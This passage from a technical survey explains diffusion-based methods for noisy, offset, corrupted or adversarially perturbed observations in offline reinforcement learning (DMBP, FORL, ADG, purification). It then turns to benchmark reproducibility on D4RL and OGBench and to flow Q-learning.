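s̆ₜ = [xₜⁱ − √(1 − ᾱⁱ) · ε̂] / √ᾱⁱ,

where xₜⁱ is the noisy state. This estimate replaces the true state in the history that the network receives for time t + 1, and so on to the end of the stretch. The loss adds up the noise-prediction errors:

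L = E[ ‖ε̂(xₜⁱ, aₜ₋₁, true history, i) − εₜ‖² + Σₘ ‖ε̂(xₘⁱ, aₘ₋₁, estimated history, i) − εₘ‖² ],

where m runs from t + 1 to t + M − 1. Yang and Xu call this a non-Markovian loss. They derive it from an objective over the entire trajectory, which asks for a high probability of the true state at every time step given the earlier estimates. They shorten the trajectory and use single jumps because running the full denoising chain at every time step would be slow. As a result, the estimates in the training history only resemble the 50-sample averages that the network receives when the agent acts.

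Yang and Xu compared different values of M with a Diffusion-QL policy on Hopper's expert data, chosen because errors accumulate more readily there. With M = 1, which leaves only the ordinary loss, errors accumulated severely and the denoiser became less useful as training proceeded. Larger values helped, especially under strong noise, but performance hardly changed beyond M = 6. They chose 6 for Hopper, 4 for Walker2d and 2 for HalfCheetah.

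They also plotted the estimates of two denoisers on the same run of the robot, with noise of 0.10. The denoiser trained with M = 6 made occasional errors but recovered, while the estimates of the one trained with M = 1 drifted far from the actual trajectory. Because both denoised the same run, differences in the robot's movement can't explain the drift.

### Results with noisy readings

The main tests use D4RL's locomotion tasks and five offline algorithms, including Diffusion-QL, CQL, TD3+BC and the robust method RORL. The same trained denoiser works with all five because training it requires neither a policy nor rewards. Yang and Xu's released code uses the policies only to evaluate the denoiser during training. Each score averages 20 episodes from each of five randomly chosen training checkpoints.

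The table gives the results for Diffusion-QL and RORL with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10.

| Dataset | Diffusion-QL, no noise | Noise | Noise, with DMBP | RORL, no noise | Noise | Noise, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 | 108.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 | 66.7 | 43.5 | 61.9 |
| Hopper expert | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 | 110.4 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
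| Hopper medium-replay | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 | 103.1 | 85.9 | 103.2 |
| Walker2d expert | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 | 104.8 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 93.1 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

Noise reduces Diffusion-QL's average over the six datasets from 90.7 to 39.4, and DMBP raises it to 71.5, recovering a little under two thirds of the loss. On every dataset, Diffusion-QL with DMBP does at least as well as RORL without it. For these tasks and this noise, estimating the state worked better than training the policy to tolerate errors.

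The recovery is nearly complete on the medium-replay data, but on the expert data it is nearly complete only for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained on expert data scores about twice as much as the medium-replay policy when readings are exact, but less under noise with DMBP (39.8 against 45.6). The likely reason is that medium-replay data include the stumbles and recoveries of a learning agent, whereas expert data contain mostly smooth running. Once noise has pushed an expert-trained robot off its usual path, the denoiser and the policy both have to extrapolate from their training data.

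DMBP does not improve RORL on Walker2d's medium-replay data, since noise of 0.10 hardly affects RORL there. At 0.15, RORL scores 89.4 without DMBP and 89.0 with it. DMBP also slightly lowers CQL's score on Walker2d's expert data, from 97.6 to 94.3 at noise of 0.10.

Yang and Xu then replaced the Gaussian noise with other errors. Uniform noise is milder than Gaussian noise of the same nominal size, because a uniform error between −0.10 and 0.10 has a standard deviation of only 0.058. On Hopper medium-replay, uniform noise reduced Diffusion-QL's score to 33.9, and DMBP restored it to 94.9. They also tested two deliberate attacks that draw 20 perturbed states and pick the most harmful. The maximum action-difference attack picks the state that changes the policy's action most, and the minimum-Q attack picks the state the critic values lowest. When DMBP is in use, the attacks choose among the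 20 denoised states, so they take the defence into account.

Attacks were harder to undo. On Hopper medium-replay, the action-difference attack with a limit of 0.10 cut Diffusion-QL's score to 9.9, and DMBP raised it only to 38.3. On Hopper expert with a limit of 0.05, DMBP barely changed Diffusion-QL's score under that attack (36.8 before, 37.1 after). Under the minimum-Q attack, it lowered Diffusion-QL's score from 66.7 to 59.2 and RORL's from 79.8 to 59.4, although the other three algorithms improved. The standard deviations of these four scores lie between 22 and 34, so the smaller drop may be chance. A real drop would not be surprising, because an attacker can repeatedly push the readings in a harmful direction, while the noise used to train DMBP is independent at each time step and averages zero.

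All these comparisons are between a policy with DMBP and the same policy without it, so they measure how much denoising helps. They give little evidence on whether a diffusion model denoises better than a simpler filter with the same inputs. On tasks where the belief probably has one narrow peak, a nonlinear version of the Kalman filter with a learned dynamics model might well perform comparably.

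Denoising also adds computation. With k = 10 and 50 samples, each time step requires 500 network evaluations before the policy can begin to choose an action.

### Filling in missing readings

A broken sensor may return nothing at all. Yang and Xu handle this case with a procedure from image inpainting. A mask marks each entry of the state as observed or missing, and the sampler starts from pure noise with 100 denoising steps instead of ten. At each step it does the following:

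1. For the observed entries, take the actual readings and add the amount of noise that belongs to the next, cleaner level.
2. For the missing entries, take an ordinary denoising step, conditioned on the last action and the earlier estimates.
3. Join the two parts into one state.
4. Add one step of noise to the joined state and repeat from step 1 a fixed number of times before moving on to the next level.

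The repetition in step 4 is called *resampling*. Noise is added to the observed entries without regard to the missing ones, so the two parts may not fit together. Each repetition lets the network adjust the missing part to the observed one. More repetitions give a more consistent state but multiply the computation required.

The model can recover a missing velocity more easily than a missing position. If a joint has moved from 0.50 to 0.54 radians in 0.02 seconds, its velocity is probably about 2 radians per second. To estimate a missing position, the model can add up velocities from the last known position, but each small error remains in the sum unless other readings, such as the angles of neighbouring joints, reveal it.

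Yang and Xu hid between one and five entries of the state, which has 11 entries for Hopper and 17 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. To test a single missing entry, they hid each entry in turn and ran ten episodes for each. To test several missing entries, they drew 30 random groups of entries and ran ten episodes for each group. DMBP considerably improved both CQL and RORL, and on medium-replay data the policies performed only slightly worse than they did with complete observations.

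The policies without DMBP received a zero for every missing entry, which made them rather easy to outperform. A policy that reads a torso height of zero will act as if the robot were lying on the floor. Filling in the last known value or a one-step prediction would have been a stronger baseline. Entries went missing only from the second time step on, so DMBP always started with one complete and correct state. A sensor that has already failed when the robot is switched on would be a more demanding test, especially if it measures position.

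### What DMBP assumes

DMBP needs clean training data. *ADG* (2025), a method for repairing corrupted datasets, points out that DMBP handles faults only at test time. The denoiser learns what true states look like from the recorded ones, so if the same faulty sensors recorded the dataset, it learns to reproduce their errors. Training the denoiser on noisy recordings and comparing its output with the simulator's true states would expose this problem.

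The derivation of the loss also assumes that the first state is known. Ada and colleagues, who used DMBP as a baseline in tests with shifted sensors, report that a naive integration needs the true initial state and performs poorly without it. Random errors in the first reading may fade if the network gives enough weight to later readings, but a constant offset persists because it shifts every reading equally, so the later ones are consistent with the wrong starting state.

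The user also has to choose a number of denoising steps that suits the noise. Suppose the sensor noise in the joint example has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the sampler starts from the level for 0.05. An ideal denoiser would then treat the reading as four times as reliable as the prediction, when it is only a quarter as reliable, and estimate 1.24 instead of 1.06. If the sampler starts from too high a level, it gives good readings too little weight.

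Ada and colleagues had to choose the assumed noise scale by trying several values under test conditions, which may not be possible for a deployed system. The best value was 0.05 for a kitchen task, 0.15 for the medium Maze2D maze, 0.25 for the large one and 0.5 for a small AntMaze. Tests where the noise level is unknown or changes during an episode would show how much DMBP depends on this choice. Tests on a robot with one precise and one poor sensor would also show this, because the starting level is the same for every entry of the state.

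Finally, the denoiser relies on the robot moving as it did in the data. Yang and Xu's tests change the observations but never the robot or the ground. If somebody pushes the robot so that the joint really is at 1.3, a filter that predicts 1.0 cannot distinguish the push from a sensor error and again estimates 1.06. Even if every later reading is correct, a filter that moves a fifth of the way toward the reading at each time step still has about a third of the original error after five steps, and the policy reacts to the wrong state in the meantime.

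## Shifted sensors, corrupted datasets and deliberate attacks

DMBP, the state denoiser, assumes clean training data and sensor errors that are independent across time steps. Constant offsets, corrupted datasets and deliberate attacks violate these assumptions. Recovering the state then requires another source of information, and the useful source depends on the fault.

### Constant offsets

FORL, the method of Ada and colleagues, is meant for sensors whose error stays constant during an episode and changes before the next one. The agent receives oₜ = sₜ + b, where the offset b is unknown. A reading of 7 could mean position 5 with an offset of 2, or position 6 with an offset of 1. The change between two readings, however, does not depend on the offset:

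oₜ − oₜ₋₁ = (sₜ + b) − (sₜ₋₁ + b) = sₜ − sₜ₋₁.

FORL's diffusion model therefore receives the recent history of actions and changes in the readings, rather than the readings themselves. This history covers 128 time steps in Maze2D and 256 in AntMaze. The model uses it to generate 50 candidates for the current state, starting from pure noise. It is trained on the ordinary clean dataset and needs no examples of offsets.

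In the maze example from the previous section, hitting the wall is informative because the agent's position stops changing while it is still trying to move. The collision leaves four possible regions, and the agent needs to know something about the offset to choose among them.

FORL forecasts the sensor offsets. Ada and colleagues assume that the true offsets of earlier episodes eventually become known, for example when a technician recalibrates the sensor. Lag-Llama, a general-purpose forecasting model that needs no training on the new data, uses these past offsets to generate many possible offsets for the coming episodes. Subtracting each possible offset from the current reading gives a set of forecast states. For each coordinate, FORL then picks the forecast state closest to any diffusion candidate.

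Suppose the reading is 7.0 and the forecast offsets are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. Subtracting the offsets gives forecast states of 6.8, 6.5 and 5.8, which average about 6.4. If the diffusion candidates are 2.0, 4.1, 5.9 and 8.2, the closest forecast and candidate are 5.8 and 5.9, so FORL's estimate is 5.8. Comparing the two sets rules out most of the forecasts and most of the regions that fit the history. At the start of an episode, FORL uses the average forecast until it has enough history to fill its window.

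Ada and colleagues took the offsets from real records of electricity demand and exchange rates and rescaled them to the range of each task's states. In the mazes, the offsets shifted the agent's two position coordinates. All the methods in the table use the same Diffusion-QL policy, and each score is an average over five sets of time series.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast, then DMBP | Diffusion candidates only | FORL |
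|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| Maze2D, large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 38.8 |
| AntMaze, small | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 75.1 |
| AntMaze, medium | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 5.0 | 48.7 |
| AntMaze, large | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen, complete | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | Not reported | 21.3 |

Averaged over the five mazes, FORL scores 54.3 and a forecast combined with DMBP scores 29.7, only one point more than the forecast alone. This small gain is expected, because subtracting a wrong forecast still leaves an error that is the same at every time step, and DMBP was designed for errors that vary.

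Without a forecast, the agent acts on a single sampled candidate, which may come from the wrong region. Using the candidates alone helps in some mazes, but in medium AntMaze the policy does better with the uncorrected readings. If the true offsets never become known, the forecaster can use FORL's own past estimates instead. This raised the score in medium AntMaze from 5.0 to 33.7 but lowered it in medium Maze2D from 57.1 to 35.4.

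FORL also depends on the quality of the forecast, because it takes each coordinate of its estimate from one of the forecast states. On one of the electricity datasets, FORL reduced the average error of the estimated state by 57 per cent compared with the forecast alone. On exchange rates, where the forecasts were worst, the reduction was only 4 per cent. An alternative rule, which picks the diffusion candidate most probable under the forecast, can choose a region far from the true one when the forecast is biased. In one test in the large Maze2D maze, the largest error under this rule was 9.33, compared with 2.40 for FORL.

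Correcting the state and training a robust policy can complement each other. In large Maze2D, the robust method RORL scored 2.8 without correction and 71.9 with FORL, almost twice the score of Diffusion-QL with FORL. A policy that tolerates small errors can't handle a large offset, but it may handle the error that remains after correction well.

Ada and colleagues also changed the offset every 50 time steps within an episode. FORL still scored 73.3 in medium Maze2D, compared with 46.0 for the forecast alone. This is a little surprising, because each jump in the offset should appear in the history as a movement that never happened. They say the method's main limitation is its restriction to additive errors. In a preliminary test in large Maze2D that also rescaled the readings, FORL scored 34.0 and the forecast alone scored 7.7.

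### Corrupted training data

FORL and DMBP learn from clean data, whereas *ADG* starts from a dataset with errors in unknown places. In its main tests, 30 per cent of the recorded states contain errors, either random or chosen to lower a critic's estimate. A harder version also corrupts the actions and rewards at those time steps.

Even when the researchers removed exactly the corrupted samples, the algorithms they tested did not fully recover, especially on small datasets. Deleting samples is simpler than repairing them, but it also leaves gaps in the trajectories, and methods that learn from whole sequences cannot use incomplete ones.

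A corrupted value in a recording can be repaired because the recording includes what happened afterwards. If a joint is at 0.50, 0.90 and 0.54 radians at three successive time steps, the middle value is probably wrong, and about 0.52 would be more plausible. ADG's diffusion models process a window of 11 time steps, five on either side of the one in question. A state denoiser that runs while the robot moves cannot use later time steps.

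The first model is hard to train. In the experiments, an ordinary diffusion model trained on the corrupted data detected some errors early in training but then overfitted to them. ADG avoids this overfitting by using *ambient diffusion*, which trains only at noise levels high enough to hide most of the corruption.

Suppose the corruption is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. After noising to a cumulative signal level ᾱ, a clean sample contains noise with variance 1 − ᾱ, and a corrupted one contains noise with variance 1 − ᾱ + 0.25ᾱ. At ᾱ = 0.95 the variances are 0.05 and 0.29, so the two kinds of sample look very different. At ᾱ = 0.5 they are 0.50 and 0.63, and at ᾱ = 0.2 they are 0.80 and 0.85. Because the difference shrinks as noise is added, treating every sample as originally clean does little harm above a certain noise level.

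Let c be the lowest noise level used in training. The procedure first adds noise to a recorded window to obtain xᶜ, then adds more to obtain xᵏ. The network predicts the noise in xᵏ, and this prediction implies an estimate of xᶜ:

x̂ᶜ = √(ᾱᶜ/ᾱᵏ) · xᵏ − (ᾱᶜ − ᾱᵏ) / √(ᾱᶜ · ᾱᵏ · (1 − ᾱᵏ)) · ε̂(xᵏ, k).

The loss is the squared difference between x̂ᶜ and xᶜ, so the network never has to reproduce the recorded values, which may be wrong. If xᶜ came from clean data, the best noise prediction under this loss would be the same as in ordinary diffusion training. With partly corrupted data, the two are only approximately equal. Raising c brings them closer but also hides more of the real signal. ADG uses step 30 of 100, which left fewer corrupted samples undetected than steps 15 or 50.

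The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Multiply each recorded window by √ᾱᶜ without adding noise, and let the network predict the noise in it. A clean sample should give a prediction near zero. Flag a time step as corrupted if the squared size of the prediction, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.2.
2. Train a second, ordinary diffusion model on the time steps that were not flagged.
3. Use this second model to denoise the flagged time steps, and put the results back into the dataset.

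Any offline algorithm can then learn from the repaired data. The tests used 12 datasets: three locomotion datasets at full size and again at a tenth of that size, three kitchen datasets, and three Adroit hand datasets cut to 1 per cent of their size. The table gives average scores before and after the repair. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the earlier part of the trajectory and a target return. RIQL and RDT are versions of IQL and Decision Transformer designed to tolerate corrupted data.

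| Algorithm | Random errors, states only | Random errors, all elements | Adversarial errors, states only | Adversarial errors, all elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
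| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the data improved every average score, but the percentage gains can mislead. CQL's gain of more than 1,000 per cent under random errors in all elements is a rise from 0.9 to 10.2, which is still a poor score. Repairing the data usually helped an ordinary algorithm more than switching to its robust version. The exception is random errors in all elements, where Decision Transformer scored 41.0 on repaired data and RDT scored 51.8 on the corrupted data. Repair also made some individual results worse. With adversarial errors in the states, RDT's score on the hammer task fell from 116.6 to 93.4.

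ADG can also fill in missing values. When the researchers set 30 per cent of the recorded actions to zero, the HalfCheetah score fell from 38.9 to 3.8, and ADG raised it to 31.3. On Hopper and Walker2d, ADG recovered a little under half of the lost score. The whole procedure took 0.78 hours on one graphics card, less time than training any of the five algorithms.

ADG works only if the errors stand out from neighbouring time steps. If a position sensor were wrong by the same amount throughout the recording, every window would be shifted equally, and the model would learn the shifted positions as normal. Detecting that fault requires an outside reference, such as a second sensor.

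### Attacks on images

An attacker who controls a camera or its data link can change what the agent observes at every time step. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied agents that play Atari games from screen images. Their attacker knows the agent's policy and can change each pixel's brightness by up to a fixed amount. The agents learn online in an unattacked game rather than offline, but the defence uses diffusion for the same purpose as DMBP.

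Knowing what a real screen looks like makes recovery possible here, because pixel noise almost always produces an image that the game could not display. Sun and Zheng trained a diffusion model on frames from 30 unattacked trajectories. When the agent plays, the sampler starts from the attacked image and runs part of the reverse process, which removes the pixel noise along with the attack. This is called *purification*, and the sampler generates four purified images at each time step.

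The agent then chooses its action pessimistically. It computes Q for every action in each of the four candidate states, and takes the action whose worst value is highest:

a = argmaxₐ minₘ Q(m, a),

where m runs over the candidates. Suppose that there are two candidates, one with a clear road and one with an obstacle. Accelerating is worth 10 in the first and −2 in the second, while braking is worth 3 in both. The pessimistic agent brakes, although accelerating has the higher average. The critic also trains on purified frames, so any distortion that purification introduces is already familiar to it.

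The next table shows results against the PA-AD attack, which uses reinforcement learning to find harmful perturbations. The perturbation limits are in brightness levels out of 255, and Pong scores run from −21 to 21. DQN is an ordinary agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN are trained to act consistently under small perturbations.

| Agent | Pong: no attack | Limit 3 | Limit 15 | Freeway: no attack | Limit 3 | Limit 15 |
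|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −19.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 18.7 | −20.0 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 19.7 | −21.0 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Purification, full sampler | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| Purification, fast sampler | 20.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

Purification made the largest difference under strong attacks. Without an attack, it lowered scores slightly, by about one point in Pong with the full sampler and by three to five points in Freeway compared with DQN. An agent that always moves forward in Freeway scores about 21 regardless of what it observes, so WocaR-DQN's score of 21.6 there is not a sign of robustness.

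In Pong, nearly all the benefit came from the diffusion model. At the highest limit, an ordinary DQN with one purified image scored 18.8, and adding the pessimistic critic raised this to 19.3, a difference well within the variation between the ten test episodes. The pessimistic critic without purification scored −21. Sun and Zheng also prove a bound on how much pessimism can reduce performance in a simplified version of the algorithm. The bound is proportional to the size of the attack, but it includes the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 for γ = 0.99, so it guarantees little in practice.

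Sun and Zheng describe their method as independent of the size of the attack, and one trained policy handled all three limits. But they used 10 reverse steps for the small limits and 30 for the largest, and they changed the fast sampler's settings between attacks. They report that extra steps did not lower the score, so a user could always choose a high number and accept the longer running time.

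They list slow running at test time as a limitation. The fast sampler uses *progressive distillation*, which trains a new model to do in a few steps what the original did in many. They report that it speeds up the agent significantly, with little loss of robustness in these games.

### False observations that look real

Purification should work less well if the attacker can replace one valid observation with another. In a simple grid world, for example, the state is a pair of coordinates, and changing them usually gives another position where the agent could be. Sun and Zheng found that true and perturbed states had very similar distributions there, so a diffusion model of valid states has little to correct. Researchers later used diffusion models to generate realistic false images of this kind, which could defeat existing defences.

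An agent's history can help it infer its true state when the appearance of a reading does not. Suppose an attacker can shift a reading by at most 0.5. A reading of 3.0 means that the agent is between 2.5 and 3.5. It then moves 0.5 to the right, so it must be between 3.0 and 4.0. If the next reading is 3.2, which allows 2.7 to 3.7, the two ranges overlap only between 3.0 and 3.7. The agent can therefore use its own movement to rule out positions between 2.7 and 3.0, even though the attacker chose both readings.

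Exact ranges are impractical in large state spaces, so Sun and Zheng approximated them with a recurrent neural network that works like a particle filter. It maintains 30 weighted guesses and updates them after each action and observation. The pessimistic critic then chooses an action as before. In the grid world, the agent earns 200 points for reaching the gold and loses one for each time step. With shifts of up to 0.5 and an attack that follows the critic's gradient, this agent averaged 176 points, compared with −53 for DQN.

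Both components mattered here. The estimate from history scored 45.7 without pessimism, and pessimism alone scored −71. This differs from Pong, probably because history only narrows down the position, whereas purification recovers a Pong frame almost completely.

A diffusion filter such as DiffPF could replace the recurrent filter, which is not a diffusion model, and might better represent separate groups of guesses about the state. An attacker makes the problem harder than ordinary partial observability because a filter learns how readings usually relate to states, and the attacker can change that relation after training. Sun and Zheng leave open how well the agent would perform against an attacker that manipulates its beliefs.

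### Unfamiliar states

Sometimes the observation is correct but the state is unlike anything in the dataset. For example, a robot may start in a part of a room that the robot in the dataset never visited. The observation has no error to remove, so the policy has to generalise.

Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a diffusion policy an extra task during training. In their method, SRDP, a shared part of the network turns the noisy action, the denoising step and the state into a vector z. One output uses z to predict the noise in the action, as in Diffusion-QL. A second output uses z to reconstruct the state, with the loss

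L = E ‖s − ŝ(z)‖².

This method adds noise only to the action, so it does not denoise states. The network receives the state s and learns to return the same s. If a faulty sensor reported 1.3 instead of 1.0, a perfect reconstruction would still be 1.3. The reconstructed state is also not used to choose the action, which comes from the first output alone.

The purpose of reconstruction is *representation learning*, i.e. shaping what the shared layers retain. A network trained only to predict actions can discard any feature of the state that didn't affect the action in the dataset. If every recorded robot in one corridor turned left, its exact position had no effect on the action, so z need not contain it. Reconstruction forces z to keep that information, which may help the network treat a new position differently from the recorded ones.

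The argument rests partly on evidence that networks trained to reconstruct their inputs can also reconstruct some unfamiliar ones, if these lie close to the structure of the training data. The SRDP paper reports faster learning and better generalisation on a two-dimensional test problem, and improvements over earlier methods on D4RL. But retaining information about a state does not ensure a good choice of action there, because the policy and the critic still have to extrapolate.

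### When two states have the same history

Some faults leave the true state undetermined. Suppose a maze has two identical corridors, at positions 2 and 8, with a solid wall between them. The agent doesn't know its offset, and everything it has done so far would have produced the same readings in either corridor. Let h be this history of actions and readings. Since P(h | 2) = P(h | 8), Bayes' rule gives

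P(2 | h) / P(8 | h) = P(2) / P(8).

The history fits both corridors equally well, so the agent can't tell which one it is in any better than it could at the start. A larger network or more samples wouldn't change that. Ada and colleagues similarly note that infinitely many pairs of state and offset fit any single reading. FORL can often choose between regions because the forecast adds information from outside the episode, but the forecast doesn't help if it fits both corridors equally well.

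A good diffusion model would generate candidates near 2 and near 8, in the right proportions. If both corridors are equally likely, averaging the candidates gives 5, which is inside the wall. Yet the average is the better estimate by squared error, the usual measure, because guessing 5 always gives an error of 9, while picking one corridor gives 0 or 36, an average of 18. Judging denoisers by squared error therefore favours those that output impossible states, and the policy will have to act on states for which it has no training data.

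FORL does not average its candidates, but it can still produce an impossible state because it matches each coordinate separately. Suppose the candidates are (1, 1) and (5, 5), and the forecast states are (1.1, 3.0) and (3.0, 4.9). The closest match is 1.1 for the first coordinate and 4.9 for the second, which gives (1.1, 4.9). This point is far from both candidates and may be inside a wall.

It is safer to pass the separate candidates to the component that chooses the action. The pessimistic rule that Sun and Zheng use can then select an action that is acceptable in both corridors, such as moving slowly. But if the goal is east of one corridor and west of the other, no single action leads towards it in both cases. The agent first has to go somewhere its sensor readings would differ between the two corridors, and a denoiser that only estimates the state from past observations will not direct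 it there.

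## From D4RL to harder simulated tasks

A high D4RL score shows that an algorithm can learn a good policy from one dataset, usually after researchers have tried several settings on the same task. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm will do well on a new task without tuning, or on tasks that need much longer plans. Researchers have since examined what produced these scores and have tested diffusion policies and planners on OGBench, a harder suite where some methods that do well on D4RL fail almost completely.

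### What D4RL leaves untested

Most published D4RL averages cover a few closely related tasks: three simulated walkers, one four-legged robot in a maze and one kitchen. Some datasets no longer separate strong methods from weak ones. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) reran standard methods on Walker2d's medium-expert data. Behaviour cloning scored 108.1, TD3+BC 110.1 and IQL 111.8. On other datasets, scores vary so much between training runs that small gaps between methods mean little. ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, averaged 84.4 on Hopper's medium-replay data, but with a standard deviation of 26.8 over five runs, so the average has a standard error of about 12 points.

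D4RL included the mazes partly to test stitching, but *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) lists D4RL's AntMaze tasks among those that do not require it. A dataset tests stitching only if no recorded trajectory leads from the start to the goal. According to the same list, D4RL's AntMaze also has no random dynamics, tests only one goal per task and needs at most about 400 time steps. The kitchen tasks do require stitching but take only about 250 steps.

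### Reproductions that reverse a ranking

Lu and colleagues list two sets of AntMaze scores for each of the diffusion policies Diffusion-QL and IDQL, one from the original papers and one from a 2024 replication by Dong and colleagues.

| AntMaze dataset | Diffusion-QL, published | Diffusion-QL, replicated | IDQL, published | IDQL, replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 76.6 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
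| Medium, diverse | 78.6 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Large, play | 46.4 | 81.3 | 63.5 | 48.7 |
| Large, diverse | 56.6 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 40.0 |
| Average | 64.6 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 59.8 |

IDQL leads by 10.6 points in the published scores, and Diffusion-QL leads by 20.7 in the replicated ones. Luck in the test episodes can't explain this reversal, because with 100 episodes per dataset and a success rate of 80 per cent, an average over four datasets has a standard error of about 2 points. The remaining possible causes are tuning, code, training seeds and how each team chose which checkpoint to report. The scores alone are not enough to determine which of these mattered or which policy is better at AntMaze.

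The problem also affects methods other than diffusion. Park and colleagues reran six goal-reaching methods on D4RL's large AntMaze with diverse data. A goal-reaching version of IQL scored 64, up from a previously reported 30, and contrastive reinforcement learning scored 79, up from 54. Quasimetric reinforcement learning fell from 52 to 37. One known difference in that case is that the 52 was the best score at any point during training, while Park and colleagues averaged the last three evaluations.

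### Tuning budgets and code differences

Offline reinforcement learning is meant for situations where trials are expensive, but researchers usually choose an algorithm's settings by running the resulting policies. Testing eight settings for 100 episodes each takes 800 trials in the environment, although the agent is supposed to learn without interacting with it. Jackson and colleagues found that many papers do this without reporting how many trials they used. Their scores therefore depend on the number of tuning trials as well as the quality of the algorithm. Some papers also use different settings, or different ranges of settings, for each task, which in effect means a different method for each task. Diffusion policies are affected too, since Diffusion-QL's AntMaze scores dropped under a single setting.

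Jackson and colleagues propose counting the trials. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, the same for all datasets. Their evaluation then works as follows:

1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the range, train a policy with each, and record its score in many episodes.
2. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random.
3. Simulate tuning with a *bandit* algorithm, which decides which policy to try next. Each trial reveals the score of a single episode.
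4. After each trial, take the policy that currently looks best and note its true average score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 500 times, and plot the average result against the number of trials.

None of the ten methods tested this way did well on all nine D4RL datasets. ReBRAC was the best method for at least one tuning budget on five datasets, and IQL was on four. Three methods that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth outside the locomotion tasks and did not beat behaviour cloning there. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion. None of the ten methods uses diffusion, but the diffusion world models whose main results come from locomotion may also do worse on other tasks.

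More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Suppose one policy always scores 60, and three others score 90 or 10 with equal probability, averaging 50. After one episode of each, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one of the three has scored 90, in which case the tuner will prefer it to the better policy. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractors" among the policies ReBRAC produced on Hopper's medium data.

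Differences in code between methods make it hard to tell which idea produced an improvement. ReBRAC, for example, trains on batches of 1,024 transitions and uses a three-layer policy network with layer normalisation, while IQL uses batches of 256 and a two-layer network without layer normalisation. Comparing the two therefore tests batch size and network design along with the learning rule. Jackson and colleagues put the components of several methods into one program, where a user can change one at a time. They replaced ReBRAC's cloning term with IQL's weighted one. At every tuning budget, the resulting method beat ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven.

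### OGBench

OGBench contains 85 datasets from eight types of simulated environment, with tasks that Park and colleagues designed to test specific abilities. The trajectories have no rewards. The agent has to learn to reach any state from any other, and its score is the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five pairs of starting states and goals.

| Ability | How OGBench tests it |
|---|---|
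| Stitching | In the "stitch" data, no trajectory covers more than four maze cells, so the agent has to combine up to eight of them |
| Planning far ahead | The "giant" mazes need about 1,000 time steps for the four-legged robot and up to 3,000 for a humanoid |
| Dealing with chance | In the "teleport" mazes, some cells send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end |
| Learning from poor data | In the "explore" data, the robot walks in a random direction that changes every ten steps |
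| Combining skills | A robot arm solves a button puzzle with up to 16.8 million button states, sometimes with more than 20 presses |

Stitching matters here even when the recorded behaviour is perfect. For example, if one demonstration moves a red cube and another moves a blue one, an agent that combines them can move both.

Another limit is that the suite is entirely simulated, with data collected by scripted controllers or random policies. Park and colleagues chose this so that researchers could change one property of a dataset at a time. They also adjusted the difficulty so that each type of environment has at least one task where the best existing method succeeds only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. A score of 30 on such a task is therefore not comparable to 30 on D4RL.

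Methods that maximise reward can use single-task versions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes how these versions fix one of the five goals and add a reward for that goal to every recorded transition. The standard set for such methods has 50 tasks across ten environments, five for locomotion and five for manipulation. Researchers mostly test diffusion policies that use a critic on the single-task versions, and goal-reaching planners on the original versions.

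### Flow Q-learning and other policies

Park, Li and Levine (2025) introduced *flow Q-learning*, which has become a common baseline on the single-task versions. It trains two policies. The first, F, is a flow-matching model that only clones the recorded actions. It turns a noise vector z into an action over several steps. The second, π, turns the same noise into an action in one step and minimises

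L = E[ −Q(s, π(s, z)) + α ‖π(s, z) − F(s, z)‖² ].

The first term trains π to produce actions with high Q-values. The second keeps each action close to the one the flow model produces from the same noise, and α sets the strength of this constraint. The gradient of Q passes only through π, so training avoids the long backward pass of Diffusion-QL. The agent acts with π, which needs only one network evaluation per action.

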